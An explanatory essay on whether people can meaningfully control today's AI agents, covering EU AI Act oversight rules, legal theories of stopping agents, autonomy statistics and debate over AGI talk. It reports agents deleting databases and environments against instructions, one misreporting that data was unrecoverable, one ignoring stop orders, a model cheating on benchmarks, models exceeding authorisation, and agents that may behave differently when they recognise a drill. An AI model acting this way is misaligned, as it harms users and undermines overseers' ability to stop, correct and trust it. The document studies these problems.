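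In a 2022 article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green surveyed 41 policies and found that they expected people to do things that the evidence suggests people can't do, such as reliably noticing when an algorithm is wrong. He also argued that such policies make matters worse, because the promise of a human check makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable, and the overseer takes the blame when it fails. He proposed requiring public agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they adopt the algorithm.

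The newer experiments support Green's first point, but they do not show that oversight is useless. The best display in the study by Hossain and colleagues more than halved the share of unsafe requests that people approved. A law that required a human approver but set no requirements for the display would have treated both set-ups as equally good.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires more than a human presence. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Makers must also enable overseers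 to stay aware of automation bias. When a system identifies someone from biometric data, two competent people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

The duty to make people aware of automation bias may achieve little. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that it is hard to enforce, and that the law's focus on the makers of systems does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. An organisation that uses a system decides how many cases an overseer must handle per hour. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), organisations that use high-risk systems must ensure their overseers are competent, but a competent person with 300 requests a day will still miss things.

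No regulator can enforce Article 14 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed it a few days beforehand. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), it will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in fields such as recruitment, credit, education and law enforcement. For AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, the date is 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that regulators can enforce an EU rule only once it applies, which is often some time after it enters into force. In general, systems already on the market when the duties begin to apply are exempt unless their makers later change the design significantly. An employer could buy a recruitment system in November 2027 and use it for years outside these rules.

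Article 14 covers uses of AI, regardless of how intelligent the system is. The high-risk uses listed in the European Commission's *AI Act* include sorting CVs, scoring exams and assisting in surgery. An agent that screened job applicants would fall under the article, while an agent that booked restaurants ordinarily would not, even if both ran on the same model. This is close to what premise 2 recommends, but it leaves out general-purpose agents that could do serious damage while carrying out everyday work.

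Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Global AI Governance Overview*, see a "human oversight paradox" in laws that require human control of systems built to act by themselves. "Paradox" is too strong a word for Article 14, which calls for oversight in proportion to a system's risks, autonomy and context of use, and doesn't require anyone to approve each step. A supervisor with firm limits on the system and a working stop button might satisfy it. The conflict is a practical one, because companies buy agents to save the time people spend watching, while Article 14 requires somebody to be able to watch effectively as the agent works, and whatever a company spends on making that possible reduces its savings.

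### When a stop order doesn't stop the work

Suppose a retailer asks an agent to cut the price of old stock. The agent divides the catalogue among 20 helper agents on rented computers, schedules more cuts for midnight and sends the new prices to three online marketplaces. At six o'clock the manager notices that the cuts are far too large and presses stop. The first agent stops, but the helpers keep running, the midnight cuts are still scheduled, and the marketplaces keep selling at the wrong prices. To stop all of it, the manager needs a list of every place where the work is running and the power to halt it in each, including on systems that belong to other companies.

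In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, develops a legal theory of this problem. He argues that stopping a system is an institutional practice as well as a technical one, and that the law has to settle who may stop what, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts.

His simplest case is the red button beside an escalator, which anyone may press, though people don't always do so. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later. A chemical plant is harder to stop because its operators have to shut it down in the right order. A railway is also harder because a halt affects other trains. Agents are harder still because control is divided among many companies and a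 capable system may work around an attempt to halt it. The retailer's agent also shows why Article 14's "safe state" needs more explanation. Halting an agent partway through a price change is a nuisance, but if it is transferring patient records between two hospitals, a halt could leave doctors without either set.

Perez had two language models from different laboratories classify reports of harm from AI, using rules he had set in advance. In about 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody had stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible in cases of economic or social harm, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional, while in cases involving agents it was mostly the technical means. The 80 per cent figure isn't a general failure rate for stopping AI systems, because a system halted in time may do no harm and never appear in such a collection.

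He also examined 40 laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may restart. Authorities have had to improvise. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. A month later Hugging Face halted the intrusion by OpenAI's agents with its own defences, without knowing where it came from.

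Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the capacity to stop an agent at every site where someone could halt it. He would also give authorities emergency powers over the infrastructure on which agents run, and give both authorities and independent evaluators access to the evidence needed to decide on a stop. Because any stop may fail, he also wants safeguards for when one does. In the retailer's case, the duty would require a working way to halt the helpers and cancel the midnight round. But a stop within easy reach can also do harm. Someone who presses the escalator button without cause may injure the riders, and an order to halt a large data centre could cut off customers who have nothing to do with the dangerous agent.

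### Is the phrase as vague as AGI?

If AGI is too vague to guide action, critics can reasonably ask whether "meaningful human control" is any better. Liu and Xu report that the term still has no universally accepted definition, and that the United States has criticised it as subjective. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) found an ambiguity that he thought had to be resolved before designers could put the concept into practice. The tracking condition also depends on whose reasons are relevant, which is a moral and political question. For example, no definition of control can settle whether a delivery robot should favour customers who want speed or pedestrians who want room to walk.

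*Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) reports that ordinary users of agents don't agree on what control means either. It analysed 698 threads from two Reddit communities in the first days after both became active, at the end of January 2026. In the community for people who run agents with the software OpenClaw, control meant permissions, limits on what an agent could execute, and ways to reverse its actions. The other community discussed Moltbook, a social network where agents post and people mostly watch. Its members were more concerned with whether an agent's words were authentic and who was responsible for them.

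The study is weaker evidence of confusion than its title suggests. A program sorted the threads into three groups of related words, and a single analyst then gave each group a label such as "human control". The two communities may have been discussing different problems. Still, a regulator who promised "human control" to both would probably fail to satisfy one of them.

"Meaningful human control" is about as vague a slogan as "AGI", but it has the advantage of dividing into parts that people can test separately.

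| What to measure | How to test it | Results from the experiments above |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unsafe requests that approvers refuse | Plant unsafe requests among ordinary ones | 45 to 76 per cent, depending on the display (Hossain and colleagues) |
| Share of hidden errors that reviewers fix | Plant errors in finished work | 39 per cent (Dissanayake and colleagues) |
| Time to stop | Order a halt without warning and time it until the last copy stops | No figure |
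| Whether people can undo an action | Try to reverse a sample of actions | No figure |
| Whether anyone understands the system | Ask the responsible person to predict what it will do in new cases | No figure |

AGI can also be divided into testable parts, as Hendrycks and colleagues showed with their ten abilities, but those parts don't measure human control. A hospital that learns its agent scores 57 per cent on a test of human abilities still doesn't know whether it can stop the agent. If it learns that the last copy kept working for 40 minutes after the order to halt, it knows it has to fix that delay.

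Companies could also game these measures, for example by measuring how quickly a system stops in a tidy demonstration with no helper agents. Inspectors can counter this by choosing the time and set-up themselves. It is harder to test whether the system itself would resist being stopped, because an agent that can recognise a drill may stop at once during the drill but not in a real emergency. Fire drills don't have this problem, since a fire burns the same way whether or not people have rehearsed.

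## How well people control today's AI agents

Premise 3 is that AI systems in use now already raise control problems. How serious those problems are depends on how much freedom people usually give agents and how often the results are bad, and a few alarming stories can't establish either. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is fairly good on the first question and poor on the second.

### How much independence people give agents

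Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions with the company's models. Some came from Claude Code, its agent for programmers, and the rest from customers who build their own agents on those models.

In Claude Code, the median turn, measured from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user, lasted about 45 seconds. Only the longest turns grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, then fell slightly. The rise was smooth, even when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic infers that its models could already handle more independence than people gave them, and that regular users were learning to trust the agent with bigger jobs. The mix of users was also changing, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but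 it fits premise 2's claim that autonomy can grow without a change in the model.

People also supervised differently as they gained experience. Claude Code asks for approval of every action unless the user turns this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned off approval requests completely in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, since someone who approves every step has little reason to interrupt. But the figures don't show that people interrupt at the right moments, and in the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, experience with agents didn't help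 people catch hidden defects.

On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more often than users interrupted it. These questions help users supervise the agent, but they are a weak safeguard because an agent that is confidently wrong won't stop to ask.

Anthropic could see only single actions by its customers' agents, so it had Claude classify a sample of nearly a million. About 80 per cent came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 per cent seemed to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8 per cent looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions. People were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on the most complex, so oversight was least common where mistakes are hardest to spot. Claude sometimes reported human involvement when there was none,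 so the true figures for involvement are probably lower. But Anthropic also can't see checks that its customers make later, or tell a real share trade from a simulated one.

The study's data end in early 2026, and heavy users have since come to use agents much more. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's figures, more than two thirds of the company's researchers were running at least four agents at once by mid-October, and over a tenth at least 16. Agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, up from 0.5. That is about 46 hours a day for one person to oversee, so most of the work must go unread.

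OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also describes a survey that asked staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30 per cent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its people. The company presents these answers as a measure of how useful agents are, but they also bear on control, because a team that values its agents this much will be slow to switch them off on suspicion alone.

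OpenAI's researchers are hardly typical, but ordinary programmers also use agents heavily. Average use of Claude Code was 20 hours a week, according to a later Anthropic report covering sessions up to April 2026.

### The length of task an agent can complete

How long people can safely leave an agent alone depends partly on how hard a job it can do. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, pays skilled programmers and other specialists to complete a set of tasks, records how long they take and then runs agents on the same tasks. If a person needs time t for a task, the agent's chance of success roughly follows

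P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the agent's "time horizon" and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half. If β is 1, the agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, though people often take it to mean that an agent can work alone for two hours. The paper also says that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people do. The tasks are more clearly defined than most paid work, with precise instructions and results that a computer can mark.

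The time horizon has grown from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. But METR's margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66, because the organisation had too few hard tasks to find the model's limit. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. A tenfold improvement from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

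In June 2026 METR couldn't give a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. The cheating is itself a small control problem, because the testers wanted the model to solve the tasks legitimately and it often cheated instead.

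METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes new tasks that are longer or call for judgement. When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

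AI agents perform less consistently inside AI companies than METR's benchmark suggests. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring the training of models but only 25 per cent at writing the software that runs finished ones. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, even after allowing for vague instructions and broken tools, agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. A leading model from early 2026 reached the same success rate on METR tasks of four hours.

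Naam uses the gap to argue against forecasts of imminent superintelligence, but the same numbers also matter for controlling today's agents. Someone has to check an agent that fails one in five 15-minute tasks, and researchers with 46 hours of agent work a day can't check it all. Part of the present problem is that agents are too unreliable for the independence people give them, rather than too clever.

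### Agents with access to personal accounts

Programmers can usually test an agent's code before anyone depends on it, but there is often no chance to test what a personal agent does with messages and money. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Fortune reports that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through accounts the user connects. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, Meta's competitor to Dots, in a month and a half, according to the broadcaster CNA.

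The companies' figures don't show how many people who open an account also hand over a bank login. But if 10 million agents each took ten actions a day and only 0.8 per cent were irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, that would be 800,000 irreversible actions a day. The share for personal agents may well be higher, since nearly half of Anthropic's sample was software work.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who has long argued that people can't control superintelligence, told a conference in Seoul in September 2026 that some users install an agent and give it "access to everything: email, banking, passwords" (Viet Nam News, 2026). He thought this "could be a bad idea".

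Companies have a similar difficulty. Tondapu cites an IBM survey of 2,000 technology executives, in which 77 per cent said they were adopting AI faster than they could govern it. Two thirds said they were accountable for AI systems they didn't fully control. IBM sells tools for governing AI, and full control is a high standard, but it is striking that so many executives admitted this about their own companies' systems.

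### Three accidents in ordinary use

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. The agent could change the live database as well as the code. Lemkin had told it not to change anything without his approval, but it deleted the database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. Lemkin discovered the loss himself. The agent told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he restored it anyway. Replit's chief executive apologised. The company began automatically separating customers' development databases from their live ones, and promised a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

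In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business let Kiro, the company's own coding agent, make changes to a live system. The Financial Times reported two months later that Kiro had deleted the whole environment to rebuild it, and that a service that shows customers what they are spending had gone down for 13 hours in part of mainland China. The engineer involved had wider access than the company intended, and Kiro could use that access. Amazon blamed human error and said the same could have happened with any tool. It then required peer review for access to live systems.

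Summer Yue works on AI alignment at Meta. In February 2026 she connected an agent running on OpenClaw to her email and told it to suggest messages to delete or archive, but to do nothing until she agreed. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to condense the conversation to make room, and it lost her instruction. She watched on her phone as the agent cleared hundreds of messages and ignored her typed orders to stop, so she had to run to her computer and shut the program down. People can usually retrieve messages from an archive or a bin, so the loss was probably small. Afterwards the agent saved her instruction as a permanent rule, but that rule is still a written instruction, like the one that had failed.

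These agents didn't need to be AGI to do damage, and better tests of general intelligence wouldn't have warned anybody. The damage depended on what the agents had access to. Lemkin and Yue had both given clear orders, but nothing outside the agents enforced them. Replit's separation of databases is a stronger fix than a new instruction would have been, because an agent that can't reach the live data can't delete it, even if it badly misunderstands the user.

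Lemkin could also have lost his data for good if he had believed the agent. An overseer who relies on the agent to explain what went wrong and whether it can be repaired is poorly placed to correct the agent.

### Whether people can find and correct the errors

Milton Mueller would probably regard all three accidents as ordinary errors. He holds that when an AI system misbehaves, it is pursuing a goal that people specified badly, and that they can find and correct the mistake. He doesn't take such misbehaviour as a sign that the machine has a will of its own. A 2016 OpenAI experiment illustrates this. Researchers rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets, without finishing the race. The program was maximising what the researchers had told it to maximise, and they could fix the problem by changing the reward.

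Everyday use gives him some support, because much of controlling an agent is explaining more fully what you want. When Anthropic sorted the reasons people interrupted Claude Code, the most common, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17 per cent of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

In summer 2026, models being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, acted on real outside systems without authorisation while safeguards were reduced. These incidents are a harder test of Mueller's view. OpenAI responded much as he would expect, by building a new test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what people have authorised. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that customers' versions have, did so 48 per cent of the time, while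 GPT-6 Astra did so in none of the cases.

That is a large improvement, but a score of zero doesn't mean the true rate is zero. If a company runs 300 trials and sees no failures, it can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 1 per cent. At a rate of 1 per cent, an agent would fail 10,000 times in a million tasks. A model may also behave better when it recognises the test, as it may in drills for stopping an agent.

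Mueller is right that none of this requires a machine with a will of its own. But autonomy lets a badly specified goal do harm before anyone can correct it. The boat in the game could circle for hours without hurting anybody, whereas a personal agent with a similar fault could send a hundred emails before its owner looked at the screen.

Lemkin's order was perfectly clear, so his instructions can't have caused the mistake. Mueller could answer that Replit or the model's developer had specified the goal badly in training. But if every failure counts as bad specification, no evidence could disprove his theory, and a bank can't use it to predict how soon its staff will find the next fault.

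Yampolskiy takes nearly the opposite view. Asked in Seoul whether people are truly in control of agents with access to computers, email and financial accounts, he replied "No, we're not." According to Viet Nam News, he reasoned that people don't know what such a system will do and don't fully understand how it makes decisions. He also dismissed many of the safeguards at large AI laboratories as "after-the-fact filtering", because they block words, topics or outputs once a model has begun to produce them. He argued that real control would mean being able to explain how the system works and predict its specific actions as well as its general behaviour.

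His standard is very high. A restaurant owner can't explain how a chef's brain works or predict every dish, but can still set a budget, taste the food and dismiss the chef. People can likewise cap an agent's spending without understanding the model. Even a filter can give people real control if it stops an action before it takes effect, as when a bank's software rejects a payment the agent has ordered. The criticism is stronger against filters that check only a model's words, because an agent can write something harmless and still delete the wrong file.

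Yampolskiy is most persuasive when he argues, like Aguirre, that a general agent's failures are harder to predict than a narrow tool's. Yue, for example, had tested her arrangement, but it failed because of the size of her inbox, which the test didn't cover. Limits on access help because they don't depend on anyone predicting the fault, but people have to set them for every account an agent can reach.

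He agrees with premise 3, but not with the distraction argument as a whole. He told the conference that his main concern was developers building ever more powerful systems, not companies using existing tools. He wants to regulate narrow tools as little as possible but effectively ban superintelligence, because he thinks people can't control something much more intelligent than themselves. He therefore clearly opposes premise 5.

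### How serious the problem is so far

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, several months before the summer's incidents, takes a position between these two. It judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for the most serious kind of loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as acting autonomously. It also warned that agents make it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm. The summer's incidents seem to support that warning, but they don't refute the report's judgement about the most serious cases, since people regained control.

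Accidents in ordinary use so far look serious but mostly recoverable. Lemkin restored his database, Amazon's service came back the same day, and Yue stopped her agent by getting to the computer. METR judges the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models to be currently low, mainly because of what the models still can't do. But people recovered from these accidents partly through luck and partly because of the kind of work they had delegated. Databases usually have backups, but nobody can take back an email sent to the wrong person, and more agents are now sending email.

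Nobody knows how often such failures happen. The public heard about the Replit and OpenClaw accidents because Lemkin and Yue described them online, and about Amazon's because a newspaper found out. People who lose a few files to an agent may blame themselves and not report it, and a company has little reason to announce a fault it fixed quickly. Failures that nobody notices aren't counted at all. Even Perez's collection of incidents can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because it doesn't record how often agents worked without trouble.

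Companies that run the models can see more of that ordinary work, but not all of it. Anthropic couldn't reliably link a customer's separate requests into a single job, so it could see an agent delete a file without knowing whether that finished the task or ruined it. An insurer could find plenty of examples of accidents caused by agents, but not enough data to set a premium for covering them.

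## Whether talk of AGI takes attention from control

Premise 4 is that the AGI debate takes attention, money or lawmaking away from controlling the systems people already use. It is the only one of the five premises that claims a causal effect in public life, so testing it means looking for that effect.

Evidence of a shift in attention could come from what the public worries about, what journalists cover, what funders pay for and what lawmakers do. These don't necessarily change together. Newspapers could fill their front pages with AGI in the same week that a committee passes a bill on shutting down agents. A foundation could also cut its grants for research on oversight without the public becoming less worried.

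Most of the evidence is about the older complaint that talk of human extinction distracts from harms such as bias and job losses. That evidence may not apply to control, because many stories about extinction involve people losing control of AI. These stories may draw attention to control even if they draw it away from bias.

### The complaint in 2023

The complaint became prominent in 2023, after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the technology. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, replied that people should recognise science fiction presented as science and attend to today's problems. In June, *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

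According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Torben Swoboda and six colleagues, the editorial claimed that talk of doomsday feeds a race between nations, which encourages investment and weakens calls for regulation. It also claimed that such talk lets a small group of technology executives dominate the discussion and shut out other views. *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply, quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

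Talk of AGI might distract from control because it is vivid. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that thought experiments about AGI paint vivid pictures that make the subject easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk.

### What headlines do to people's worries

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the complaint on members of the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, none of whom took part twice. The first, in February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

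In each experiment, one group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened.

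The table shows how far the headlines about extinction moved people's ratings.

| What people rated | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12, not a clear effect |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May), not a clear effect | +0.07, not a clear effect |
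| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May), borderline | +0.11, not a clear effect |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They didn't consistently make people less worried about present harms, and in February they may have made people slightly more worried. In June, participants in every group still thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, though they rated the impact of the two about equally.

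The fall of 0.42 points in May is the only sign of distraction. It just missed the usual standard for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. It did not recur in June, when more people took part and each rated every statement. Judging from the published figures, the June result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A large distraction effect on individuals therefore looks unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

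In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post, went further and said the experiments had shown that the distraction claim is false. The experiments can't establish that, and they provide even less evidence about premise 4.

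The headlines in the study were about extinction, not about whether AI has reached AGI. The AGI debate could be more distracting, because people who read an argument over whether Astra meets a definition may learn nothing about control, while those who read that machines may escape human control at least learn that control matters. The present harms in the study were also familiar ones, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, and not agents that delete files or ignore an order to stop.

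Participants using a rating scale can also rate every risk as serious, whereas a committee has to divide a limited number of sitting days among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, is broadly right to treat the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, while leaving open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' agendas.

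### Four alleged effects on institutions

Swoboda and colleagues examine the institutional side of the complaint. They reconstruct it as a claim that talk of extinction has four effects. For each one, they ask whether it exists, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

The first alleged effect of talking about AGI is more hype and investment. Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT prompted both the investment and the fear. More investment could also pay for work on present problems.

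Critics also say that talk of extinction lets technology executives dominate policy while arguing for self-regulation. Swoboda and colleagues accept that executives are prominent, but point out that tobacco and energy companies gained similar influence through wealth, usually by playing down risks. Many people from universities and civil society also signed the best-known statement on extinction risk.

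A third allegation is that companies steer public discussion towards future risks. The paper finds little sign of this. When Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, Google's chief executive called them unacceptable and the company took the feature offline. Frightening the public about future AI would also be a risky way for companies to avoid regulation now.

Swoboda and colleagues use California to answer the claim that lawmakers follow AI companies' lead and write laws for imaginary machines. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. One of his reasons was that it overlooked smaller, specialised models that might prove just as disruptive. In this case, concern about smaller models helped to defeat a bill on catastrophic risks, which is the opposite of the effect claimed.

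The paper shows that critics have not established the links they rely on, and that most of what they describe has other explanations, but it doesn't show what lawmakers would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. California might have passed two more laws on present harms, or no more. One of the seven authors also works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so the paper does not come from a neutral party. But it concedes that some distraction is possible, because a few measures, such as cleaning biased data, may do little against existential risk.

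### Who gets the money

In 2023, critics of talk about AI causing human extinction feared that it would take resources from research on present harms. Swoboda and colleagues cite Grunewald, who found that year that organisations working on AI ethics were still receiving funding and that Google searches on the subject had grown or held steady. For example, in August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. The foundation's 2021 grant to the group had been $570,000 over five years, so the annual amount roughly quadrupled just after the alarm about extinction.

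This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse, but it doesn't rule out a slower loss. Foundations plan grants months ahead, and when a whole field is growing, a cause can receive more money each year while its share shrinks. Searches are a poor guide too. *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June* describes a jump in Google searches for both terms that began on 5 June 2025, lasted until the start of August, and has no obvious explanation.

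The history of research on control is evidence against premise 4. Bostrom, Good and Soares came to the subject by thinking about machines far more intelligent than people, and their work helped to create the field that now studies how to stop ordinary agents. If nobody had taken AGI seriously, there might have been more money for research on bias, but probably less for research on control.

The AI Now Institute has a better case about public money. It recalls that in the 1980s the American government spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, seeking broad advances in AI, and got little for it. It also fears that officials who expect AGI to produce scientific discoveries may see less need to fund science. Both examples show how grand hopes for AI can misdirect public money, but the loss would fall on other research in general rather than on the control of AI in particular.

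### What lawmakers do with limited time

A trade-off is most plausible in lawmaking, because a legislature meets for a fixed number of days. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) argues on these grounds that policymakers and researchers should spend most of their time on more urgent risks. Brookings also welcomed governments' shift in focus away from existential risk at their Paris summit that year.

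Brookings based its advice partly on a forecast that general intelligence was remote, and it saw no evidence that agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. The work OpenAI's research agents were doing by October 2026 has made that judgement out of date. Time is still scarce, but there is now less reason to assume that the harder problems can wait. Meta donates to Brookings, which says that donations don't influence its findings.

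The AI Now Institute argues that if everyone believes some company will soon build AGI whatever happens, governments have "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing systems affect their citizens. It also thinks that talk of existential risk has narrowed the debate to whether AI development should speed up or slow down, and has encouraged an arms race with China.

Export controls are its best example of policy shaped this way. In July 2026 three bills to restrict the sale of AI chips to China were reportedly set for inclusion in the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*. Such bills take up lawmakers' time and do nothing to help a hospital stop a faulty agent. But senators have ordinary military and commercial reasons to restrict chips, and nobody has shown that these bills displaced one on oversight.

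*AGI Hype*, an opinion post, explains why companies might welcome the distraction. It compares four outcomes, depending on whether laws target AGI or narrower AI and whether AGI arrives. It concludes that the industry does best if lawmakers prepare for AGI and it never comes, because companies can then sell controllable products under loose rules. This assumes that a law written with AGI in mind places no burden on today's products. That is true if the law takes effect only when AGI arrives, but a duty to test whether models can break into networks costs a company money whether or not anyone calls the model AGI.

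The clearest trade-off on record is in the programme of the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of the four round tables on risk dealt with catastrophic dangers, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. Time spent on catastrophic dangers could not be spent on those other subjects. But losing control of AI is one of those catastrophic dangers, so the trade-off supports the older complaint far better than it supports premise 4.

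AGI did not seem to keep American politicians from acting on more immediate matters in 2026. Transformer reports that in July New York's governor halted construction of large new data centres for a year. The halt responded to present costs, though it did nothing to improve control of AI systems. The House of Representatives was in recess from September until November, as The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* notes, so September's AGI claims can't have displaced much of its business.

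### The reaction of September 2026

Events in September 2026 offer a rough test, outside the laboratory, of whether talk of AGI takes attention from control. Brockman and Huang made their claims about AGI on 3 and 6 September. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI on X of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote a blog post in favour of slowing down, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

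Coxon's post had over 150 million views within two days (Forlini, 2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with 6.1 million for a very similar resignation post from OpenAI in 2024 and about 1 million for one from Anthropic in February 2026. As recently as March, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) described a public that had lost interest in the subject.

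The AGI claims don't seem to have prompted the two researchers' posts, although the claims came first. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes the posts at length, and the quoted passages are about superintelligence that improves itself and don't mention AGI. Coxon called the attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot". The call to slow down also predates the AGI claims, since more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed a letter in July asking the government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development.

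Lichtenberg offers two other explanations. The first is that Americans had turned against data centres since February, so a warning about AI reached an audience already angry with the industry. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) likewise notes that Americans were already souring on AI over jobs and power bills. The second is an availability cascade, in which a belief seems more plausible each time people hear it, so more of them repeat it. A cascade can start by accident and spread a true warning as easily as a false one.

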